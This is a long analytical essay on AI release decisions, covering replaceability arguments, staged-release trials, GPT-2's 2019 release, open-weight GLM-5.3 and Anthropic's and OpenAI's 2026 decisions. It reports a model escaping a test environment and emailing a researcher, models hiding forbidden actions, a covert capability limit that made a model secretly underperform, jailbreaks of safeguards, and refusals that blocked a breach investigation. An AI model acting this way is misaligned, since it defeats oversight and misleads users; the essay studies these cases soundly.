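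This is a good reason for an engineer to refuse to work on a release that she believes is wrong. It is a weaker guide for a company, since people harmed by a more careless rival gain little from the company's refusal to take part. But in George's case it is given that his replacement would be worse, whereas a developer that calls its rivals less careful is guessing and has an interest in believing it.

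Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed no one, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover answers that if it takes a hundred such acts to do a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of that harm.

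Developers repeat the bandits' mistake when they dismiss the danger from a series of releases because each adds too little for a test to detect. Glover's principle is less useful when a rival would cause the entire harm instead, because then the developer's release doesn't add even a fraction of the harm.

Derek Parfit discusses both kinds of case in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one example, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform together. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people elsewhere. Someone who credits each rescuer with an equal share of the lives saved would stay, because a quarter of a hundred is more than ten. Parfit says you should go, because the fifth person can replace you and 110 people then live instead of 100.

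In another example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit concludes that both still act wrongly, because an act that makes no difference by itself can be one of a set of acts that together do harm.

A developer that appeals to replaceability has to show that its position is more like the rescuer's than the gunman's. The rescuer uses her freedom to save ten identifiable people. If a developer can point to a comparable good, such as hospitals that its release would protect sooner, its argument deserves an answer. If its only argument is that a rival's release would do the same damage, it is in the gunman's position. Parfit's example still leaves a practical problem, because a gunman who lowers his weapon saves nobody unless the other gunman does the same.

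### Three developers instead of two

The same problem arises in a reply to the critic who compared AI developers to a careless laboratory. According to that reply, the catastrophe would probably happen even if one developer dropped out.

In the reply's example, each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The first developer to succeed determines the outcome, because a safe system would prevent later dangerous ones. With two developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. The chance that the first system is unsafe is 90% of that, or 86.4%.

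| Developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of doom | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points to a risk of almost 90%. The critic accepted that dividing the total equally among the developers was too simple.

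Another participant objected that developers believe they improve the odds, so they don't justify themselves by their small marginal risk. To test that belief in the example, suppose the third developer has a 50% chance of making its system safe, while the other two still have 10%. Each is equally likely to be first, so the chance of doom with all three is 0.992 × (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or about 76%, which is 10 points lower than with only the two careless developers.

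To break even, the third developer needs about a 19% chance of making its system safe, nearly twice its rivals' chance. The calculation leaves out any pressure its arrival puts on the other two and any help it gives imitators, so it would need a higher chance if the other two hurried in response. A company that enters a race for the sake of safety needs evidence that it is much more careful than its competitors and that its entry won't make them more careless.

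The critic's moral objection still holds despite the arithmetic, because all three developers could remove the danger by stopping together. The critic also warned that developers can make each marginal increase look smaller by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed.

The critic added that if a single project were this dangerous, nobody would want to run even the first. The developers would then be in a stag hunt, a game in which each prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the others to do so. Amodei told Perrigo that his 2022 decision resembled a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by going ahead whatever the other does.

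Whether rivals would "release it anyway" depends on which of these games they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would release it unless something outside the game changed their incentives. In a stag hunt, they would release it only because they expected others to, so companies that believe the replaceability argument help make its first premise true. Releasing a moderately risky model probably resembles a prisoner's dilemma, since the company earns the income while other people bear most of the harm. Companies have far less reason to want to be first with a system that is likely to kill them.

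## Choosing between partial and full release

A developer can usually limit who uses a model, what they may do with it or which version they get, instead of opening it to everyone or keeping it to itself. It can relax those limits later. In the example of the industrial controllers, giving the model to defenders six months before anyone else at least halved the harm that an open release would have caused.

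A partial release can also give the developer information about the model's safeguards that its own tests can't, but this requires giving access to people hired to attack those safeguards. Software maintainers can use a head start to repair their programs, but they have little reason to attack the model. A developer that wants both the repairs and the information has to include both groups.

In 2019, staged release meant publishing small versions of a model before the largest one. Developers now mostly use the term for offering the same model to more and more people. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures, describes first offering a model to a few selected customers through a hosted service, where the developer can update or withdraw it with little disruption. A technical expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public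 Goods* (2026) suggested that developers of open models first publish their research, then offer a hosted version, and finally publish the weights.

### Planning a trial

A developer that starts with a small release because it is short of computing power shouldn't mistake that release for a safety trial. To learn from a partial release, a developer has to plan it like an experiment and write down beforehand the question it wants to answer, the signs it will watch for, the date on which it will decide, and the results that would lead it to widen access or stop. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) list staged release among the measures that reduce risk, and ask developers to check their risk-management steps before each major decision to go ahead.

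Birch, the invented company whose safeguards stop only 90 in 100 serious attempts at misuse, could use a trial to find out whether its repairs have worked. Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What Birch writes down |
|---|---|
| Question | Do the repaired safeguards stop at least 99 in 100 attempts by skilled attackers? |
| Signs to watch for | Successful attacks, methods that spread from one account to others, harmful requests that the classifiers missed |
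| Date of the decision | 90 days after the first users get access |
| Widen access if | 300 independent attempts all fail and Birch finds no serious misuse |
| Repair and repeat if | An attack succeeds and Birch can fix the weakness |
| Stop if | Birch can't fix the weakness, or someone uses the model in a serious attack |

Birch can't answer its question by giving vetted customers access and waiting for misuse. In the earlier example, one user in 100,000 made a serious attempt at misuse. Even if vetted customers did so at the same rate, Birch should expect only 0.1 attempts from 10,000 of them, so it would learn almost nothing from 90 days without one. It would need 30 million users to see about 300 attempts. Paying skilled people to attack the model is quicker and much safer.

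Several experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) thought that staged release helps a developer find unforeseen risks early and gives it time to adapt its safeguards. But experts in the survey also warned that some risks may appear only with more users or more varied ones, and that a malicious user can wait for the full release before trying anything serious. The developer can partly make up for the absence of these malicious users by hiring people to attack the model before full release. For risks that depend on scale, it has to widen access in several steps and monitor the model's use after each one.

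A developer that begins with a limited trial should set a date for deciding whether to release the model fully. Without a date, the trial can turn into permanent access for a favoured few. But if the company promises the public a launch date and a tester finds a problem the day before, acting on it would mean breaking that promise.

### GPT-2 in four stages

The best-known staged release is OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It is tiny by today's standards, but its ability to write whole paragraphs that made sense surprised many people at the time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) warned that people might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The company published the smallest of four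 versions and withheld the rest. It called this an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version published | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions and a simple method for detecting it |
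| August | 774 million | A report on the model's social effects |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and code for a better detector |

When OpenAI published the second version in May, it said it had considered, among other things, how easily people could produce coherent text with each version, how soon others would publish something similar, what misuse had come to light, and how much demand there was for good uses. It thought many groups could already train a similar model, so publishing this one would add little risk.

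OpenAI also gave four research groups access to the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the groups' work. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's fake news, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how terrorists and extremists might use the model. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its text, and a group at the University of Oregon developed tests for bias.

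Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article and picked out the most readable results. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, compared with about 75% for the two largest versions, which was statistically similar to the result for real articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters affected credibility less than going from 355 million to 774 million.

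The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned the model on four collections of extremist writing and found that it could then produce text with a consistent ideology. Another group's detector missed most of this text, although it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. OpenAI's detector was right about 95% of the time on the largest version's output. Solaiman and colleagues thought detection alone was not enough, because people who knew about a detector could adapt their text to evade it.

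OpenAI also monitored forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people talking about misuse but no clear case of it, and the talk had died down by mid-May. The people involved seemed to have little technical skill. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't observe governments or sophisticated criminals in this way.

This evidence made OpenAI confident enough to publish the full model in November. The Cornell result was especially useful because the researchers had tested the largest version itself, which was better evidence than nine months without visible misuse of weaker versions. But OpenAI had not announced in advance which findings would make it withhold the full model, so outsiders could not tell how bad the results would have had to be.

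### The students who copied GPT-2

While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, other people were trying to reproduce it. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy using free computing from Google. The work took him about 200 hours and cost €600 to €800 in additional computing. He announced that he would publish the copy on 1 July and invited people to change his mind.

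According to the forum post *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, which quotes him at length, Leahy was still inclined to publish after an hour's conversation with three OpenAI researchers. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, then persuaded him not to. Leahy still stood by most of his arguments about GPT-2, but he had concluded that the precedent mattered more. He believed that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to be used to respecting one another's safety concerns by then. Leahy (2019) published his decision on 13 June.

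Leahy's copy was also much weaker than GPT-2. His *Addendum* reports its scores on three word-prediction tests, including one where it scored 43.79 against GPT-2's 18.67 (lower is better on all three). He thought it might be less dangerous than even OpenAI's smallest version. He still withheld it because someone might have used it as a shortcut to a better model, and because publishing it would have undermined his argument. The decision had little direct effect on safety, but it showed that a developer could disagree with OpenAI and still choose to respect its caution.

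Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, made the opposite choice. In August, they and their colleagues published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy, described in *OpenGPT-2*, that scored similarly to the original on most tests. The students had no experience with language models, and Google again provided the computing, worth about $50,000. They reasoned that many others could do the same and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

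For roughly the last three months of its staged release, OpenAI was therefore withholding a model very similar to one that anyone could download. The two sides had also failed to communicate. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions, without success, while Solaiman and colleagues complained that they mostly couldn't find out how far others had got in copying the model. OpenAI had discussed Leahy's plan with him, but it took only one other team to make the model public. If publishing was a mistake, this is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

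### Was the delay pointless?

Many researchers thought so from the start, and some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's dissertation, which uses GPT-2 as a case study, notes that open sharing was routine and expected in AI research.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, tried to set out the arguments for and against delaying the model's release. He estimated that other organisations would need about $100,000 and at least a couple of months to copy the model, which gave everyone time to prepare. But he thought the most serious threat came from foreign governments running disinformation campaigns, and they could easily spend that much. A delay would also keep the model from small organisations that might have helped with the defence. Howard said he didn't know what OpenAI should do.

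The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for digital rights, objected mainly to how OpenAI had withheld the full model. The company had let a few journalists try the model before independent researchers could study it, and had published a list of dangers without a rigorous assessment. It had also compared its decision to keeping a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. EFF pointed out that nobody could issue a fix for people's tendency to believe fake news, and that OpenAI had set no date for publishing the model.

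Hugh Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Society protects itself from deception by learning that it is possible. Most people know that a photograph may have been altered, so fake photographs have done less damage than once feared. Zhang put GPT-2 in the deceptive group and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, questioned the widespread assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

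The critics were probably right that GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI feared. Jack Clark, who worked on the release, later concluded in an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) that people often foresee the right AI risks but are bad at predicting when the harm will come and how widespread and severe it will be. By then, anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for about $20.

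But Zhang's argument would not justify publishing today's most capable models. Knowing that a model can break into hospital networks doesn't protect a hospital, and Zhang thought that sufficiently destructive technologies should never be easy to get. The delay also had fairly minor drawbacks, since small versions were available throughout and the full one came out within nine months. A precaution can be reasonable even if it later proves unnecessary. Whether the delay was reasonable depends on how serious its drawbacks were, how bad the harm from release might have been, and how likely the developer was to discover a problem in time.

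### What a trial is worth

Suppose a developer can open a model to everyone today or run a trial for one quarter first. If the model is safe, full release today yields 100 units of benefit, 25 of them this quarter and 75 later. If it is unsafe, full release causes 400 units of harm. The developer's tests leave a 15% chance that it is unsafe, so full release today has an expected net benefit of 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400, or 25 units.

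A trial has fewer users, so it yields only 10 units this quarter if the model is safe and causes a loss of only 40 if it isn't. Suppose the trial reveals 80% of unsafe models, which the developer then withdraws. The other 20% go on to full release, and each causes a further loss of 400. A safe model still yields its 75 units after the trial. Staging the release is then worth 0.85 × (10 + 75) − 0.15 × (40 + 0.2 × 400), or about 54 units, more than twice as much as full release now.

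| Situation | Full release now | Trial first |
|---|---|---|
| The trial reveals 80% of unsafe models | 25 | 54.25 |
| The trial reveals 31.25% of them | 25 | 25 |
| The trial reveals none | 25 | 6.25 |
| It reveals 80%, but the developer can withdraw a failed release, which limits its cost to 150 | 62.5 | 61.75 |

A staged release is better than an immediate full release only if the trial detects more than about 31% of unsafe models. If it detects none, the developer loses 15 units of benefit if the model is safe, or causes 40 units of harm if it is unsafe, and then makes the full release anyway. If the trial is good at detecting unsafe models, a clean result lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 15% to about 3%.

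The advantage also depends on how likely the developer initially thought the model was to be unsafe. If that probability were below about 5%, full release now would be better. Many small upgrades to existing models probably fall in that range. The trial can be the better choice even with many false alarms. In the original example, it would do worse than immediate release only if it stopped more than 46% of safe models.

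The last row of the table describes a full hosted release that the developer can roll back. If the developer notices a failure quickly enough to limit the loss to 150, the two options are almost equal, and the trial is better only if it reveals more than 83% of unsafe models. A developer can therefore have good reason to test a model with partners before publishing its weights, but still open a hosted version to everyone at once. For the hosted release, the developer must be able to detect a failure, because the ability to switch a model off is of little use during an attack that nobody has noticed.

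These figures count harm to everyone, but a company may count only its own losses. Suppose the developer receives all the benefit but bears only a quarter of the harm. Full release now is then worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100, or 70, to the developer, and staging is worth 72.25 − 0.15 × (10 + 0.2 × 100), or 67.75. The company would prefer to skip the trial, although staging is worth more than twice as much as full release to the world. Its board should check whose losses the calculation includes before accepting an argument for immediate release.

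### When nobody can recall the weights

A developer that publishes weights can't limit a failure by rolling back the release, so a trial beforehand is usually more valuable. Testing a hosted version with its safeguards in place doesn't show what someone could do with the weights, so some testers need to remove the safeguards and train the model for harmful uses, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss.

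Z.ai tried a staged release of this kind with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. According to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026), the model had the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Z.ai credited the improvement to post-training, the training that follows a model's initial run. The company wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". That is a little surprising, since Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks.

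Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. It then widened access, offered the model as a hosted service, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The plan reported by TechNode and Axios set the release for two weeks after launch but did not specify any result that would have stopped it.

Two weeks is very short for studying a system's effects on society. Solaiman writes that substantial research of this kind generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. The delay also gave defenders little head start. In the controller example, a two-week delay reduces the harm from attackers by 1 unit out of 18 or 24. Z.ai announced at launch that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. If maintainers had learned of all the serious flaws that day, they would have had to repair more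 than 70 a day to finish before the weights came out. Even so, the partners may have found dangers that Z.ai had missed, and the short trial set a precedent for longer ones.

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues used this release as an example in their framework, which sorts open-weight models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if outsiders modify the model, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, so the developer should limit or stage the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access or hosting the model while deciding whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the model has crossed a threshold that the developer set beforehand, and the developer suspends the release.

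The thresholds are stricter for open weights than for hosted models. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what a well-equipped group could make it do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The same model could be too dangerous to publish today but acceptable once defenders have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. Developers weigh these factors using their overall judgement, since the framework gives no formula for combining them.

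Its yellow zone leaves a difficult question about how a staged release should end. If the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, and users can remove them once they have the weights, completing the stages does not make publication safe unless something else has changed in the meantime. Tests may have shown that the model was less dangerous than the developer feared, defenders may have made their repairs, or the developer may have altered the model. For GLM-5.3, Tse and colleagues give the order of the steps but don't explain which of these changes had happened. Anthropic later found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in most of its simulated tests, so the safeguards can't have made publication safe.

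Altering the model before publication is the most promising of the three, because a user can't switch on a capability the model never had. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on data without hazardous material are much harder to teach that material later than models that developers tried to correct after training. Methods for making a trained model forget have worked poorly, and researchers have undone some of them with as few as ten unrelated training examples. Filtering the training data also has limits, since a user can supply the missing information through a search tool. Z.ai could have considered publishing a version without the training in hacking. A skilled group might have added that training itself, but it would have needed time, money and expertise that a download does not require.

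### The case for full release

The most general argument for full release is that a developer that chooses its own users will miss people who would have put the model to good use. This applies to both hosted services and open weights. Solaiman and colleagues found that people had used the early versions of GPT-2 to complete computer code, correct grammar, write poetry and play games. OpenAI probably could not have picked all those users from a list of applicants.

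Open weights have further advantages. Tse and colleagues point out that researchers can examine the model's internals, check the developer's claims and attack the model as a real adversary would. A hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company. People can adapt it to languages that commercial developers neglect, a benefit that *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, had already described in earlier language models. New companies can build on the model instead of training their own at great expense, so a few large developers have less control over the market.

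Full release also lets many more people work on defence. Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's open models, had a security breach in 2026 that involved OpenAI's models. Axios reported that Hugging Face investigated the breach with GLM-5.2 after leading American models refused to help. The American models' safeguards were meant to stop attackers, but they also blocked a victim's requests. Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 itself, so it did not need another company's permission to defend its systems.

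That case is good evidence that defenders benefit from open weights, but attackers benefit too. In the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Which side gains more depends on the skill involved. Howard thought in 2019 that a large community would be better at defending against disinformation than a few attackers would be at spreading it. In software, an attacker needs only one serious flaw left unrepaired on any machine, so public access helps the defence more when repairs spread quickly.

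The benefits of outside scrutiny also depend on when it happens. If researchers find a dangerous fault only after the developer has published the weights, attackers can keep using the faulty version. Researchers can do much of this work before publication if the developer gives them the weights under an agreement, so the case for open weights doesn't rule out a staged release first.

### What partial release costs

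Partial release gives some people an advantage over others. A company with early access to a powerful hacking model can protect itself, sell security services and learn to use the model before its competitors. This advantage tends to go to large organisations, which are the easiest to vet and the most likely to know someone at the developer. The concern applies as much to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders, as to Z.ai's partners. One remedy is to share results instead of access. Alongside GLM-5.3, Z.ai started a programme in which the maintainers of open-source software can have a GLM model check their code for flaws. Small projects can benefit without going through the vetting that the model's direct users face.

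If partners hold the weights, having more of them also raises the risk of a leak. If each partner has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten partners and 39% with fifty. A hosted trial avoids most of this risk, but partners then can't examine the model's internals. The developer could give most partners a hosted version and let a few research groups work with the weights on its own secure computers.

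Outside checks are weaker when the developer decides who may carry them out. The Stanford report warned in 2021 that auditors might fear losing their access if they published unflattering results. OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners, summarized by Solaiman and colleagues, shows how much control a developer can have. Partners had to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it and could not publish without written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. They also accepted unlimited liability, while OpenAI's own was "significantly limited". OpenAI had a legitimate reason to keep dangerous details private, but the agreement also let it decide which details were dangerous.

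*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Partners could then criticise the developer without risking their access, and the board could include groups the developer would not have thought of. The board would need the developer's cooperation and enough expertise to recognise a dangerous applicant. It could also help with disputes over publishing findings, since a developer might otherwise call a finding unsafe because it was embarrassing.

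A partial release run as a trial is wasteful if its results could not change the decision about full release. It delays full release for the developer and the public, and may leave both more confident than the evidence justifies. A developer can help prevent this by publishing its plan before the trial and the results afterwards, including how many people attacked the model, how long they had and what they achieved. Outsiders could then check whether the developer widened access because the model had passed or because the planned date had arrived.

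## Two decisions of 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each trained a model that was far better at hacking than anything they had offered the public. Anthropic gave its model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra for several weeks, then released it to everyone but restricted its strongest hacking abilities to approved testers. The US government intervened twice between the two decisions. Both companies explained their decisions in unusual detail, so outsiders can tell fairly well what each company decided from evidence, what it may have copied from others and what the government imposed.

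### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

While Anthropic was still training Mythos Preview, early results suggested that the model would have very strong general abilities. The company was worried enough to take a new precaution. Before letting staff use an early version widely, it spent 24 hours checking the model for misalignment to get some assurance that the model wouldn't damage Anthropic's computer systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) and announced that it would not release the model to the public.

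A one-day review mostly catches faults that appear often. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000 and reviewers watch it do 1,000 tasks, there is about a 90% chance that they will see nothing wrong. Anthropic was worried about rare faults. Mythos Preview was by nearly every measure the best-aligned model Anthropic had trained, but the company had occasionally seen its models take clearly forbidden actions and, more rarely, apparently try to hide them. According to Winsome Marketing's *Claude Fable 5 Release*, Mythos Preview broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and emailed a researcher. Anthropic also found problems in its safety processes only after staff had started using the model.

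The release decision depended mainly on the model's hacking ability. Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks without human help. Anthropic called this a striking leap over its earlier models, the best of which was Claude Opus 4.6. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* puts the overall jump from Opus 4.6 at several release cycles. Anthropic reasoned that general access to these skills could speed up attacks. It therefore offered the model through Project Glasswing to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only.

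Anthropic stated outright that its safety framework did not require the restriction. Its overall conclusion was that catastrophic risk remained low.

| Danger | Anthropic's rating in April 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Strong classifiers and access controls |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low even with general release, but with substantial uncertainty | Weak judgement on open-ended scientific problems |
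| Misaligned models | Very low, but higher than for earlier models | Good behaviour in most tests, but greater ability to do damage |
| Automated research | Below the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model | Unusually fast progress that Anthropic attributed to causes other than AI-assisted research |

The rating for new weapons had some experimental support. Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to use the model to construct catastrophic scenarios. Every plan had critical shortcomings, whereas leading experts could consistently produce largely feasible plans. The rating for automated research depended more on opinion, because the model had reached the top of the scale on many of the company's tests.

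Hacking isn't in the table because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it. The policy uses "catastrophic" only for the worst outcomes, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. For legal compliance, Anthropic also uses a lower bar, which includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. A wave of hacks on hospitals and banks could meet that lower bar without being catastrophic under the policy. Anthropic was therefore consistent when it rated the catastrophic risk low and still withheld the model.

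Anthropic's decision was an unusually pure example of case-by-case judgement. The company restricted Mythos Preview because of what the model could do, although none of its rules required it to. It wasn't following its own custom either, since it had never before published a system card for a model that it didn't sell generally. Its policy would also have allowed it to release Mythos Preview to everyone, so the public was relying on the judgement of a few executives.

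### What the head start was worth

By 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Winsome Marketing was reporting that more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity had been found with Mythos Preview. If the figure is right, defenders found an average of about 160 a day. Maintainers may not have fixed them all, which would reduce the benefit, though it was probably still large.

Rivals caught up with Mythos within months. In late June, about eleven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, a source told CNN that OpenAI and the US administration considered GPT-5.6 to be "on par" with Mythos, according to a copy of the report on Hiru News. An anonymous comparison is weak evidence, but the administration took it seriously enough to ask for limits on GPT-5.6 too. The open-weight GLM-5.3 took about five months to catch up.

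Critics suspected that the warnings were partly advertising. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* contrasts the two companies' alarming statements with their ever bigger models and their plans to sell shares to the public. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also tells investors that it is powerful, and a funding round that May valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Anthropic may well have profited from the warning, but it gave up general sales of its best model for nine weeks. There was also independent evidence for the danger, since Britain's AI Security Institute measured a large jump in hacking ability in its own tests.

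The complaint that Glasswing favoured large organisations is harder to answer, although the ones that run widely used software have the best claim to early access because their repairs protect the most people. OpenAI made a similar complaint about the government's list for GPT-5.6, objecting, in words quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, that this kind of access process keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners.

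### Opening the same abilities with more safeguards

Anthropic changed course in June, releasing Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Anthropic (2026) described them as two configurations of one new model. It had changed the protection around the model rather than training a safer kind of model. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards.

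The most important safeguard was a set of classifiers that blocked dangerous requests and many that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls the extra blocking a safety margin. An attacker who finds a narrow trick for getting past the classifiers will usually get help only with something in that margin, such as routine debugging, and not with the dangerous requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passed certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

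A classifier with a wide margin stops more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. In a hypothetical example, a developer receives 100,000 coding requests a day, 100 of them harmful. A narrow classifier stops 90 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 500 harmless ones. A wider one stops 99 and wrongly blocks 5,000. The developer therefore blocks 4,500 more harmless requests a day to stop nine more harmful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm those nine could cause, so the same company can reasonably use a wide margin for hacking and a narrow one for offensive jokes.

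Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers also spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would, so it kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, although it knew customers would dislike this. The testing therefore provided much better evidence for opening Fable 5 than a comparison with rivals' products would have.

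One of the restrictions was a mistake. Anthropic secretly limited how well Fable 5 would help with AI research, then dropped the policy a day after launch when researchers and developers accused the company of sabotage (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Users who don't know that a model is deliberately doing worse work may rely on the result instead of going elsewhere, as they could after an open refusal. Nobody outside the company can judge whether a secret limit is reasonable.

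### What the government asked of Anthropic

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government issued an order that made it switch them off. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) cites an administration official who said that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos. The official also said that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release of its newest models, and that the Commerce Department imposed export controls when that failed. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

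Anthropic mentions no earlier request in either of its statements about the order. It complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. A senior official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company had been unwilling to address the problem. The officials had an interest in making Anthropic look stubborn, but two separate reports describe a refused request. The government most likely asked first and gave the order when Anthropic refused.

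The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that all eight other models it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
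- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how easily an attacker can turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion and low on the second, since it opened up only routine defensive work. The other two criteria look less reassuring. Anthropic described the reported method as little more than asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws, which takes little skill. An official who saw such a simple request get past safeguards three days after launch could reasonably have worried about what else would. But that worry was a reason to run more tests, and other models' results would have quickly shown that this finding added little to what attackers already had.

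Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would halt nearly all their new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The official who spoke to Axios said the government wanted the model locked down until it had strengthened its own security systems, a separate reason for the order that had little to do with the jailbreak. Developers can reasonably consider how well society can withstand an attack when deciding whether to release a model, but they know less about this than the government does. Anthropic could have weighed the government's concern properly only if the government had explained it.

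The government approved limited access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies by Bove's account. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. By then Anthropic had added a classifier against Amazon's technique, and it promised government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to settle, because, as Bove points out, an open dispute with the administration could have obstructed its plans to sell shares. Anthropic chose how to repair the safeguard, but the government decided that Fable 5 would be unavailable for more than two weeks.

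### What the government asked of OpenAI

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked the company to offer the model at first only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American company in advance to restrict a model's launch. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began with 20 partners, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving customers one by one.

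OpenAI's limited launch looked much like Anthropic's in April, and The Information compared the two. But Altman gave his staff a different reason, saying the government had asked for it. He thought agreeing was the fastest way to a wide release. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

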